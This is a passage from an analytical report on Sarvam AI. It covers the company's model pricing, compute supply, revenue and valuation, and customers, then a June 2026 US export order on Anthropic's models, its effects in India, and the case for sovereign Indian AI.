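| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 126 | 20 | 390 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 200 | 20 | 950 |

Rs 25 is about $0.26. Kanchwala's November article gives $0.15, citing a post on X, but that figure is consistent with an average price over three input tokens and one output token. If Sarvam used a similar mix in July, the November average would be less than a fifth of the July price.

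The rates for Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are introductory and last until the end of 2026. Sarvam AI has also listed the 105B's price without the offer, at Rs 15 for input and Rs 60 for output. At that price, its output would cost slightly more than DeepSeek's on Sarvam's own service. The current price may therefore reflect Sarvam's wish to attract developers more than its costs, and some of the investors' money may be paying for the discount.

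Any customer can call most of these models and pay by the token. For the largest, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Sarvam reserves capacity for each organisation that requests it, according to the company's *Open-Weight Models*. That makes sense for a model that needs many chips and has few users, since Sarvam would otherwise have to keep those chips ready for requests that might not come.

The table also gives a rough idea of what the trillion-parameter model might cost to use. If it used ten times as many active parameters as the 105B and the price rose in proportion, a million output tokens would cost Rs 250 (about $2.60) at the introductory rate. That would be well below GLM-5.3's price, but customers would also compare quality.

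### The builder platform

Sarvam also presented Epoch Builder Edition at the conference, a platform for organisations that want to adapt or train models themselves. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that it offers base models, datasets, training infrastructure and deployment tools. Sarvam expected banks, government departments and start-ups to use it, and planned a private preview in August and a general release in late 2026.

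ANI describes two new multilingual models on the platform, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Neither appears in Sarvam's public model catalogue. They may be available only to preview customers, or Sarvam may have changed its plans. If the 70B model uses all its parameters for each token, training it would have taken slightly more computation than the final training run of the 105B model.

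This platform could also require a lot of Sarvam's capital, because customers who train models need large groups of chips for days or weeks at a time.

### Sarvam's supply of chips

In June Raghavan told Agarwal that Sarvam had lined up long-term access to GPUs and might need more of them to keep growing. Sarvam has not published the number of chips, the supplier, the price or the length of the contract. Kanchwala reports that Sarvam has access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Kumar said in November that the company had obtained Token Factory's GPUs privately, without government support. Sarvam therefore probably pays more for them than the mission charges.

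One possible supplier is Yotta, the data-centre company that provided the chips for Sarvam's first allotment. Nvidia says Yotta's cloud service will have more than 20,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which customers can rent as they need them. Whoever the supplier is, Sarvam is likely to spend some of Nvidia's $25 million investment on Nvidia chips.

Sarvam has larger ambitions in Odisha, where it signed a memorandum of understanding with the state government in February 2026, before the plan with HCLTech. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Announces Sovereign AI Partnerships with Indian States* describes a 50-megawatt AI facility that would serve the state's needs and supply computing to the rest of India. At the price HCLTech's chief executive accepted in July, the facility would cost about $3.1 billion, ten times what Sarvam raised in the round. Other companies, lenders or the state would therefore have to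 pay for nearly all of it.

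## Sarvam's customers, revenue and valuation

Sarvam's revenue was about $4.7 million in the year before the round, and investors valued the company at more than 300 times that. Millions of people had spoken to its voice agents by then, but the calls were cheap and a grant covered some of them. For the new investors to earn a good return, Sarvam's revenue would have to grow roughly a hundredfold in five years.

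### Revenue and losses

HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2026) reports that Sarvam had no revenue in the year to March 2024, Rs 1.50 crore (about $160,000) in the following year, and an unaudited Rs 45.10 crore in the year to March 2026. The $1.5 billion valuation is about 317 times the latest year's revenue, and the pre-money valuation of about $1.2 billion is about 250 times.

Inc42's company profile, *Sarvam AI*, lists much higher revenue of Rs 29.1 crore for the year to March 2025. Inc42 may have counted all of Sarvam's income, including interest on money from earlier investors. At 7 percent, $41 million in the bank would earn about Rs 27 crore a year, nearly the whole difference. This explanation is only a guess. HCLTech's lower figure is safer to use because HCLTech reported it to the stock exchanges as Sarvam's turnover.

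HCLTech did not report Sarvam's profit or loss, and Sarvam does not appear to have released audited accounts for the latest year. Sarvam almost certainly lost money that year. Inc42 lists 425 employees, and payroll alone would exceed that year's revenue if employees cost more than about $11,000 a year on average. Even with the roughly 200 people Sarvam had in June, the threshold would be only about $24,000, and AI researchers cost far more than that.

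In Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026), Vivek Raghavan put the cost of Sarvam's work at $25 million to $30 million, more than five times the company's latest annual revenue. He may have meant only the cost of computing, because the government valued its support at $26 million, which falls within that range. He also said that Sarvam could not have built its model without that support.

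The revenue figure in HCLTech's filing seems to be the latest available. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) still used it in late August.

### Why heavy use brings in little money

In June Sarvam AI said its platform handled more than 2 million conversations and 10 million API calls a day. An API call is a request from a customer's software to one of Sarvam's models. The company also said that its speech models transcribed over 500,000 hours of audio a month and that customers were using its document model to digitise more than 35 million pages.

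Sarvam sells large volumes at a very low price per unit. In January and February 2026, the non-profit EkStep Foundation gave 20 organisations 500,000 minutes each of calls by Sarvam's voice agents. Sarvam's *Listen at Scale* (2026) values the grant at Rs 1 crore, or one rupee (about one US cent) a minute. The organisations used 7.4 million minutes and reached about 5 million people in 31 days. At that rate, the calls were worth about $78,000. In a later programme with three other suppliers, access cost less than one rupee a minute, according to EkStep Foundation's *The Partner Ecosystem*.

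Pratyush Kumar said in September that Sarvam had handled 350 million minutes of voice calls in the previous 12 months, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). At one rupee a minute, those calls would bring in Rs 35 crore, or $3.7 million. Banks may pay more than the charity rate, and Kumar's 12 months only partly overlap with the financial year, but heavy use at such prices is consistent with total revenue of Rs 45 crore.

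The API calls may bring in even less. At Sarvam's normal November prices for the 105B model, a request with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs less than Rs 0.04. Ten million such requests a day would bring in about Rs 13 crore a year. Kumar also said in September that Sarvam served 400 million API calls a day, 40 times the 10 million it had given in June and repeated at its July conference. He may have meant 400 million a month, which would be about 13 million a day.

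The revenue figure also covers only the financial year to 31 March, before most of the growth that Sarvam reported in June. The company said conversations had doubled in two months and API calls had tripled in three, so it was probably earning more per month by the time HCLTech invested.

But the number of conversations is a poor measure of what customers got from them. In one campaign under the EkStep grant, Sarvam's agents made more than 1.4 million calls to build profiles of people with disabilities. They connected with about 420,000 people, and 83 percent of these conversations lasted more than 15 seconds, which Sarvam counts as meaningful engagement. The campaign produced about 51,000 profiles, or one for every 27 calls. This may still be cheaper than sending out field workers, who Sarvam says reach 10 to 15 people a day.

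Many of these campaigns also end after a few weeks. Krishnadevan (2026) argues in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round* that Sarvam's usage figures show adoption but not that customers come back. An investor would want to know how many customers renew their contracts and whether they spend more each year, but Sarvam has not published either figure.

### The calls to farmers

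Sarvam said in June that its voice agents had collected "high-quality data" from 17 million farmers for India's agriculture ministry. This work probably grew out of a pilot for the Digital Crop Survey, the ministry's twice-yearly record of what farmers are growing on each plot of land. The pilot ran from 1 to 24 October 2025 and reached more than 400,000 farmers in Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat, Odisha and Kerala, according to Sarvam's *Digital Crop Survey*.

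A voice agent usually uses one model to transcribe what the person says, a language model to choose the reply and a third model to speak it. The agent telephoned farmers and asked them, in the local language, about the crops in the ministry's records. Farmers could confirm or correct the records, and Sarvam used WhatsApp messages to settle details that needed more precision. Sarvam then identified the villages and sub-districts where farmers' answers most often differed from the records, so the ministry could send inspectors there instead of surveying whole regions again.

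The ministry planned to extend the calls to up to 80 million farmers in February and March 2026. If the 17 million come from this expansion, it reached about a fifth of that target.

Sarvam published the number of farmers reached, but not how many answered all the questions, how many corrected their records or how often the agent misunderstood them. It says the pilot achieved "high connectivity rates" without giving a rate. The most useful test would be to compare the farmers' phone answers with the crops inspectors find in a random sample of their fields. Sarvam does not report such a test, so the only support for its description of the data as high-quality is its own claim. The calls could still help decide where to inspect, because that only requires errors to be more common in the places Sarvam flags.

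### The insurance campaign

Sarvam's other large example is an insurer's nationwide voice campaign, which "supported low cost policy renewals for 45 million policyholders". Sarvam has not named the insurer, but two of its customers, SBI Life and the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation (LIC), are large enough to have that many policyholders.

It has not described the calls either. In a typical renewal campaign, the insurer supplies a list of customers whose payments are due, and the agent has their policy details when it calls each one. It reminds the customer of the due date, answers simple questions and explains how to pay, or passes the call to a person. Sarvam's *Voice agents that sound human and deliver results* advertises much the same process, in which the client sets a goal, the agent uses the customer's details during the call, and the client can afterwards see what happened.

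In another Sarvam campaign, in Bihar and Jharkhand, an agent that advised village officials on government policy was at first accurate only about half the time. Sarvam reports that accuracy rose above 95 percent after the team improved the agent's reference material.

The 45 million could be the policyholders Sarvam called, those who answered or those who renewed. Many would have renewed without a call. The insurer could measure the calls' effect by leaving a random group off the list and comparing renewal rates. If the calls raised the rate by one percentage point and the average premium was Rs 10,000 a year, the insurer would keep 450,000 more policies, worth Rs 450 crore in premiums. One-minute calls to all 45 million people would cost it about Rs 4.5 crore at one rupee a minute. If Sarvam could show such a result, it could charge much more than it does by the minute, so the missing renewal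 figure also matters to its valuation.

Competitors do publish results of this kind. Gnani.ai's *Top 5 Life Insurance Company revives lapsed policies with Voice AI* reports a 1.30 percent gain in conversions and a 44 percent saving in operating costs for an insurer trying to win back lapsed customers. These are the seller's own figures for an unnamed client, but they measure the outcome the client was paying for.

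Sarvam has given more detail about a campaign for the National Health Authority, which offers free health cover to people aged 70 and over. The agents made more than 2.5 million calls and reached 1.4 million people, of whom about 230,000 were interested in enrolling. Average daily enrolment rose by 42 percent in 30 days. The rise is better evidence than the number of calls, but Sarvam does not compare it with the change in places that received no calls, and other publicity may have contributed. AI4Bharat, which Kumar co-founded, was responsible for studying the results of the wider programme, so that research would not be fully independent either.

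### Who the customers are

Sarvam's named customers and partners are mostly financial companies and public bodies.

| Sector | Customers and partners | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | SBI Life, LIC | Customer service by voice and support for sales agents at SBI Life |
| Lending and payments | IDFC, Tata Capital, CRED | Multilingual voice calls at Tata Capital |
| Airlines | IndiGo | AI for passengers and staff |
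| Central government | Aadhaar authority, agriculture ministry, National Health Authority, defence ministry | Identity services, crop records, health enrolment, military applications |
| State governments | Maharashtra, Karnataka, Uttar Pradesh, Odisha, Tamil Nadu | Feedback calls, checks on benefit records, planned computing centres |

SBI Life, which serves more than 80 million customers through 350,000 distributors, could become one of Sarvam's largest accounts. Elets BFSI's *Sarvam AI Partners with SBI Life to Deploy Multilingual AI* reports that the insurer will offer voice service in 11 Indian languages.

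The Aadhaar authority has been a customer since March 2025. According to Sarvam's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians*, Sarvam's models run on the authority's own computers, which are cut off from outside networks, and residents' data never leaves those computers. A foreign company that sells access only through its own servers could not meet that condition. Raghavan's years at the authority may also have helped Sarvam win the work.

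In October Sarvam announced a five-year agreement to develop AI for the armed forces' operations, training and decision support. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding with the headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff, so it may not commit the ministry to spending any particular amount.

Sarvam does not publish the share of its revenue that comes from government. It is also hard to decide which customers count as government, because the state owns most of LIC and controls SBI Life's parent bank. Sarvam's dependence on the government is clearer in its costs, since the government's computing support was worth more than five times the revenue Sarvam earned from all its customers in the latest year.

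The number of business customers is also uncertain. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, gives a figure of 500 enterprise clients, which it attributes to Business Standard. If that is right, the average client paid less than $10,000 in the year to March, even if none of the revenue came from government. Most would then be running small trials or using the service lightly.

### How much growth the price assumes

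Investors expect Sarvam to grow, so a better test of the price is how much revenue it would need later. Suppose that in five years a buyer values Sarvam at ten times its annual revenue, which is generous for an established software company. Sarvam would then need $150 million in revenue to be worth $1.5 billion. It could reach that by doubling its revenue every year, but at that valuation its June investors would have made no profit.

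An investor taking this much risk might want a return of at least 25 percent a year. The company would then have to be worth about $4.6 billion after five years. At a valuation of ten times revenue, that would require revenue of $460 million, 97 times the latest figure. The table shows the result for other multiples, counting from the year to March 2026.

| Value as a multiple of revenue | Revenue needed for no gain | Yearly growth | Revenue needed for a 25% return | Yearly growth |
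|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $300 million | 2.3 times | $920 million | 2.9 times |
| 10 times | $150 million | 2.0 times | $460 million | 2.5 times |
| 20 times | $75 million | 1.7 times | $230 million | 2.2 times |

Sarvam's revenue grew 30-fold in its latest year, but from almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that Sarvam sells no more shares. Selling more would raise the value the company has to reach, and Raghavan told Business Today in March that its ambitions would need sustained funding.

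Sarvam could hardly earn $460 million from voice calls alone. At one rupee a minute, it would need about 44 billion minutes of calls a year, which is 125 times the total Kumar reported in September and about half an hour for every person in India. It would have to sell more valuable work, such as handling a whole insurance claim, or charge for results.

Krutrim, another Indian AI company, had revenue of about Rs 300 crore in the year to March 2026, nearly seven times Sarvam's, and made its first annual profit, according to Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*. Krutrim was India's first AI "unicorn", a start-up worth at least $1 billion. If it is still worth $1 billion, its valuation is about 32 times its revenue, a tenth of Sarvam's multiple. Investors may reasonably pay more for a company that develops its own large models than for Krutrim, which now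 concentrates on cloud services. But Krutrim's results suggest that renting out computing is currently the easier way to make money from AI in India.

### Why investors paid it, and why others have doubts

Investors are betting on Sarvam's team and on the growth of a market that is still small. Pankaj Mitra, a partner at Bessemer, said the founders combined "research depth, engineering talent, and institutional trust". Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, an earlier investor that did not join this round, told Business Today that Indian companies were spending perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, or low hundreds of millions at most. He thought the market could eventually reach tens of billions. On his figures, $460 million would exceed Indian companies' current annual spending on AI but be a small share of the market he expects.

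Raghavan expects revenue to come from industries such as insurance, banking and telecoms, which employ millions of sales and field agents. Most of their customers complete purchases by speaking in a local language, and Sarvam could assist those conversations or handle some itself. Regulation also helps, since banks often have to keep data in India, and defence systems may have to run without an internet connection. But Mohapatra warned that large companies would test Sarvam against the big cloud providers, and that these customers were "not default wins".

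Doubts about the price mostly concern that competition. Sharma and Goel point out that businesses will compare Sarvam with open models as well as closed foreign ones, and that it must keep improving its models while controlling the cost of running them. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in Pune told them that if Sarvam failed, it would become a consultancy or a maker of applications that add little to foreign models, unable to afford its own research.

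The American companies already have far more users in India. Dhruvaraj cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users there in May 2026, Google's Gemini 229 million and Anthropic's Claude 72 million. Between April and June, Indian consumers spent about Rs 113 crore on ChatGPT and about Rs 62 crore on the Claude app. Either amount is more than Sarvam earned from all its customers in a year. Sarvam mainly sells to organisations, so it has not lost this money directly. Spending on Claude rose nearly 19-fold in a year, which supports the investors' belief that Indian demand can grow quickly.

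Sarvam has begun to focus more on sales. In March Kumar said the company set technical goals instead of financial ones. By November it had hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former managing director of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer, according to Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026).

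## The US order on Anthropic's models, three days before the announcement

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to withdraw both for almost three weeks. American companies have far stronger models than Sarvam, but the order gave Sarvam a concrete example of the risk it had been warning about. The press had reported HCLTech's investment a month earlier, so the order did not cause it, and there is little sign that it changed the price.

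### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, or 2.51 am on Saturday in India. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's reason was that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that hostile actors might exploit. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow, gave users only what they could already get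 from other public models, and did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic shut off the models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address shows roughly where a customer is, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

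On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on its future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

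### A licence requirement sent by letter

Legally, the order was a licence requirement. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can send a single company a confidential letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, saying that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences for its foreign users, but that would hardly have worked for a service open to the general public.

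Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as restricting both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. The second is known as a deemed export. If an American company gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

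Deemed exports matter a great deal to Indian IT companies because their engineers often work inside American clients' systems. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the restriction could apply to foreign employees and contractors who reached the models through a company's internal tools. The partial clearance of Mythos 5 might not have helped these engineers. It covered the listed organisations and "their foreign national employees", according to the text quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On that wording, an American bank on the list could have let its own Indian staff use Mythos 5, but not an HCLTech engineer working on a project there, because the engineer is employed by HCLTech.

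It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone in Bengaluru sends a question to a server in the United States and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that in 2016 the department said potential access to technology alone was not a release.

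The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a foreign company can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. This is a good answer to the government's argument, although distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code.

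Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government a better argument. Some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter also named the models, not any type of answer.

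The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. At least one company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and the legal question seems unresolved.

Until then, American export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips. The Commerce Department has regularly used the same kind of letter to stop American companies selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This letter covered most of the world's population.

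A new rule can stop the next shipment of chips, but the H100s already in an Indian data centre keep working. A hosted model runs on the supplier's machines, so the supplier can withdraw it within hours from customers who have built their software around it. Sarvam's dependence on Nvidia is therefore a real risk, but a slower one than its customers' dependence on a model like Fable 5. TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) reports that a Biden administration rule would have kept India out of the least restricted group of countries for advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

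The bureau responsible for export controls could easily send another such letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve such letters (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review ordinary licence applications.

Congress may also settle the doubt about remote access in the government's favour. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein observes that the House would have had little need for the bill if the existing rules clearly covered such use.

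### What Indian companies lost

Every Indian customer of Fable 5 lost access to it that Saturday. India is one of Anthropic's largest markets, with 5.8 percent of Claude.ai website and app use, according to The Wire. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and teams that had been using Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to that model. The companies most at risk were those whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model and had no fallback.

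Ashish Tandon, who founded the Indian security company Indusface, described the shutdown to NDTV as "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction". He said teams had lost frontier models overnight, with no warning and no recourse.

Indian organisations probably had no access to Mythos 5 before the order. The Wire cites an NDTV Profit report from early June that India had been allowed to use an earlier version, Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic had not mentioned India when it expanded the programme, and in July the Indian IT ministry was still asking to join.

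The timing was awkward for the big IT companies. Tata Consultancy Services had announced a partnership with Anthropic the day before the order, including plans to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Infosys and HCLTech also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The main reports on the industry's reaction are Business Today (2026) and *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026), a Moneycontrol article reprinted by HFS Research. They quote analysts and consultants on the effects, but neither includes a response from these three companies or names an Indian company whose work had stopped.

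The analysts expected little immediate disruption, because most of the partnerships were still limited to training and pilot projects, and the larger IT companies worked with several AI developers. But Iti Choudary of the research firm Everest Group expected delays and contract reviews for projects that relied on the most advanced Claude models. Prashant Yadav, a consultant at Amrop India, said most current AI work does not need the newest models.

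Satish Viswanathan, a former managing director at Accenture India, said IT companies might now have to test each use on several models, rewrite their prompts for each model and build in a fallback. A bank that automates its loan applications with Claude, for example, would want to know in advance how many more errors a substitute would make. Clients would presumably pay for that work, so the order could bring HCLTech business whether or not the substitute came from Sarvam. The order also strengthens the case for the mix of private and outside models that HCLTech's chief executive recommended in July.

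### Kumar's warning

Pratyush Kumar responded on Sunday 14 June, a day before Sarvam announced its funding. He wrote that AI users should not "confuse access with ownership, or adoption itself as advantage", and that a company whose most important technology had "external control loops" had to accept that it was vulnerable. Business Today reports that he called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty. He then described Sarvam's work on chips, models and products, and said that the company was aiming for tens of megawatts of computing in India by 2027 and was hiring.

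Kumar had an obvious interest in drawing this distinction, but it is sound. An organisation that had downloaded Sarvam 105B could have kept running it despite an order like the one in June. An organisation that uses the model on Sarvam's servers has only access, and depends on Sarvam and the Indian government instead of Anthropic and the American one. That is probably an improvement for an Indian bank, because it can take its complaints to Indian courts and officials.

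A downloaded model can also come from outside India. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) found that Indian companies were increasingly considering the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Sarvam 105B was weak at fixing real software, so a programming team that lost Fable 5 would have done better with Opus 4.8, which it could still use, than with Sarvam 105B.

Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, said that "globalization is dead" and urged Indian organisations to try smaller domestic and open-source models, according to Outlook Business. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports proposals for a $5 billion annual fund, more than 20 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget.

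### The government's response

The Indian government had chosen the developers of its 12 AI projects by September 2025 (Entrepreneur India, *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders*, 2025), so the US order cannot have prompted the projects. The order did give newspapers a reason to write about them again, and four days after it, Business Today (2026) presented the government's backing as a response to the ban. The support listed in that article adds up to about Rs 2,194 crore ($230 million), from Rs 2.61 crore for the start-up GenLoop to Rs 1,058.52 crore for the BharatGen consortium.

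The government's next steps were more modest. It began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control and asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's plans, according to the Free Press Journal. S Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said India still wanted Mythos to test its critical software but could not wait for it. The ministry was using other models that he considered "around 60-70% as capable". CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, had set up a separate environment for these tests, as IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported in mid-July.

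Gupta does not name the substitute models. They are unlikely to have been Indian, given how far Indian models trailed the leading ones, so the ministry may only have spread its dependence over more foreign suppliers. Having more suppliers would still make it harder for one order to stop the work.

India also asked Washington for reassurance in late June, when Krishnan raised the issue at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that India had joined in February. Afterwards he said US officials had indicated that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

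The understanding was oral, and the account of it came from the Indian side. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, Krishnan sounds less than certain, saying "I think there was an understanding". The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official whom Krishnan had met, promised only a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models when asked about the talks. Five days after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile", and a bank could not base its risk plan on an oral assurance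 from one part of such a government.

The assurance would not help with models that India had never received. At the end of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the US government's request, and delayed the full public launch. Indian companies did not lose access to a model they were already using, but they had to wait for the new one.

Gupta writes that Washington kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5 after lifting those on Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both. Anthropic is more likely to be right about the formal position, since it received the letters. But the company was still consulting the government about which foreign partners could join Project Glasswing, so India needed American agreement either way, and was still negotiating in mid-July.

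In November India joined another American-led agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says it covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, and Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds AI infrastructure and technology security. The declaration is more relevant to India's future chip supply than to its use of any particular American model. The United States does not appear to have cut India off from another model by early December.

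### Did the order affect the round?

The order came too late to explain the deal. Moneycontrol had reported the deal's size, lead investor and valuation on 14 May, four weeks before the order, and none of them had changed by 15 June. HCLTech published its stock exchange filing about 63 hours after the order. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and it was too short to negotiate the purchase of a tenth of a company.

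No public evidence suggests that the two companies brought the announcement forward to take advantage of the news, though they could have. The press had been reporting on the deal for a month, and it was due to be signed around then anyway.

The August investors paid the same price as HCLTech, though the effects of the US order were widely known by then. Sarvam had probably agreed the terms in advance, so investors may have valued the company more highly after the order even though the price stayed the same. A new round at a newly negotiated price would be a better test.

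The order may have brought in some of the smaller investors, but probably not Nvidia or Glade Brook, which reports had named as likely participants before it was issued. The other August investors provided only about 9 percent of the round's total.

The order changed how the press presented the investment. The Moneycontrol article of 15 June cited the investment as an example of Indian IT companies that had "already started to take sides" and were backing sovereign models. A day later, Business Today discussed it in an article about the risks of depending on American AI. Readers could easily have concluded that HCLTech was reacting to the order, but it had planned the purchase before Fable 5 was released.

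It is harder to say whether the order contributed to the rise in HCLTech's share price on Tuesday 16 June. Investors had known about the order since the weekend and could trade on it all Monday, before HCLTech published its filing that evening, so Tuesday's rise more likely reflects the filing or other news. But the order may have made investors more enthusiastic about a deal they had expected since May.

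Any lasting benefit to Sarvam would come through its customers. Experts told Gupta that companies that switched models would be slow to switch back, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, staff training and regulatory certification. From November, Sarvam could serve these companies through Token Factory even if they had chosen Chinese models. Sarvam has not published figures showing how many customers it gained because of the order.

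## Vivek Raghavan's case for Indian models, compute and talent

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's co-founder, argues that India has to train its own AI models and run them on its own computers, because other countries can cut off access to theirs. The US order on Anthropic's models and an earlier case involving an Indian oil refiner both support his claim about access. But India imports its AI chips, so during a cut-off his plan would let it keep using the AI it already had, but not keep up with the leaders. The weakest part of his case is his proposal that India back a few "national champions", for which Sarvam would be an obvious candidate.

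### The argument

Raghavan made his case to Agarwal on 16 June, the day after the funding announcement. Parts of it appear there only in the reporter's paraphrase. With one step added from another Business Today article that quotes him, the argument runs like this:

1. Foreign companies and governments can withdraw access to AI, so India "can't rely on anybody else".
2. National security, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure will increasingly depend on AI, so India can't do without it.
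3. The United States and China are "way ahead", and India has to catch up.
4. Catching up will probably take more money than India is investing today.
5. A country that depends on foreign platforms finds it harder to improve its own models and to control its data.
6. India should therefore build computing capacity, train models and run them at home, recruit top researchers, and give a handful of "national champions" enough long-term capital.

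Few people would dispute the third and fourth steps. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) gives the size of the gap, and Sarvam's $300 million round equals about 2 percent of the Indian figure.

Raghavan's case is weak where it moves to training models, because an Indian company worried about losing access could download an open-weight model. He responded to this objection in a February speech covered by The Tribune's *India must develop sovereign AI to avoid 'digital colony' risk* (2026), saying that AI is a core technology that India must understand at a fundamental level. A team that has trained one model can train the next without depending on others to keep publishing good ones. Much of his case rests on this argument, which is more about skills than access.

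In an earlier column, *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem*, Raghavan wrote that the aim was about control and resilience, "not about isolation". He does not ask for self-sufficiency, so it would be unfair to reject his argument just because India will keep buying foreign parts.

### The Nayara Energy case

Business Today's article on Raghavan's views also mentions Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that lost its Microsoft services in July 2025. Nayara owns about 8 percent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft held 49.13 percent of its shares. Four days later, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams, Business Recorder reported. Nayara said it could no longer reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

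The company moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Rediff could carry new messages but could not recover the old ones from Microsoft's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The interruption lasted eight days.

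This is good evidence that a foreign supplier can cut off an important Indian company. It also adds to the June order, because no government seems to have told Microsoft to act. *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft was apparently following its own reading of European sanctions. An Indian company can therefore lose a service because its supplier fears breaking the law in another jurisdiction.

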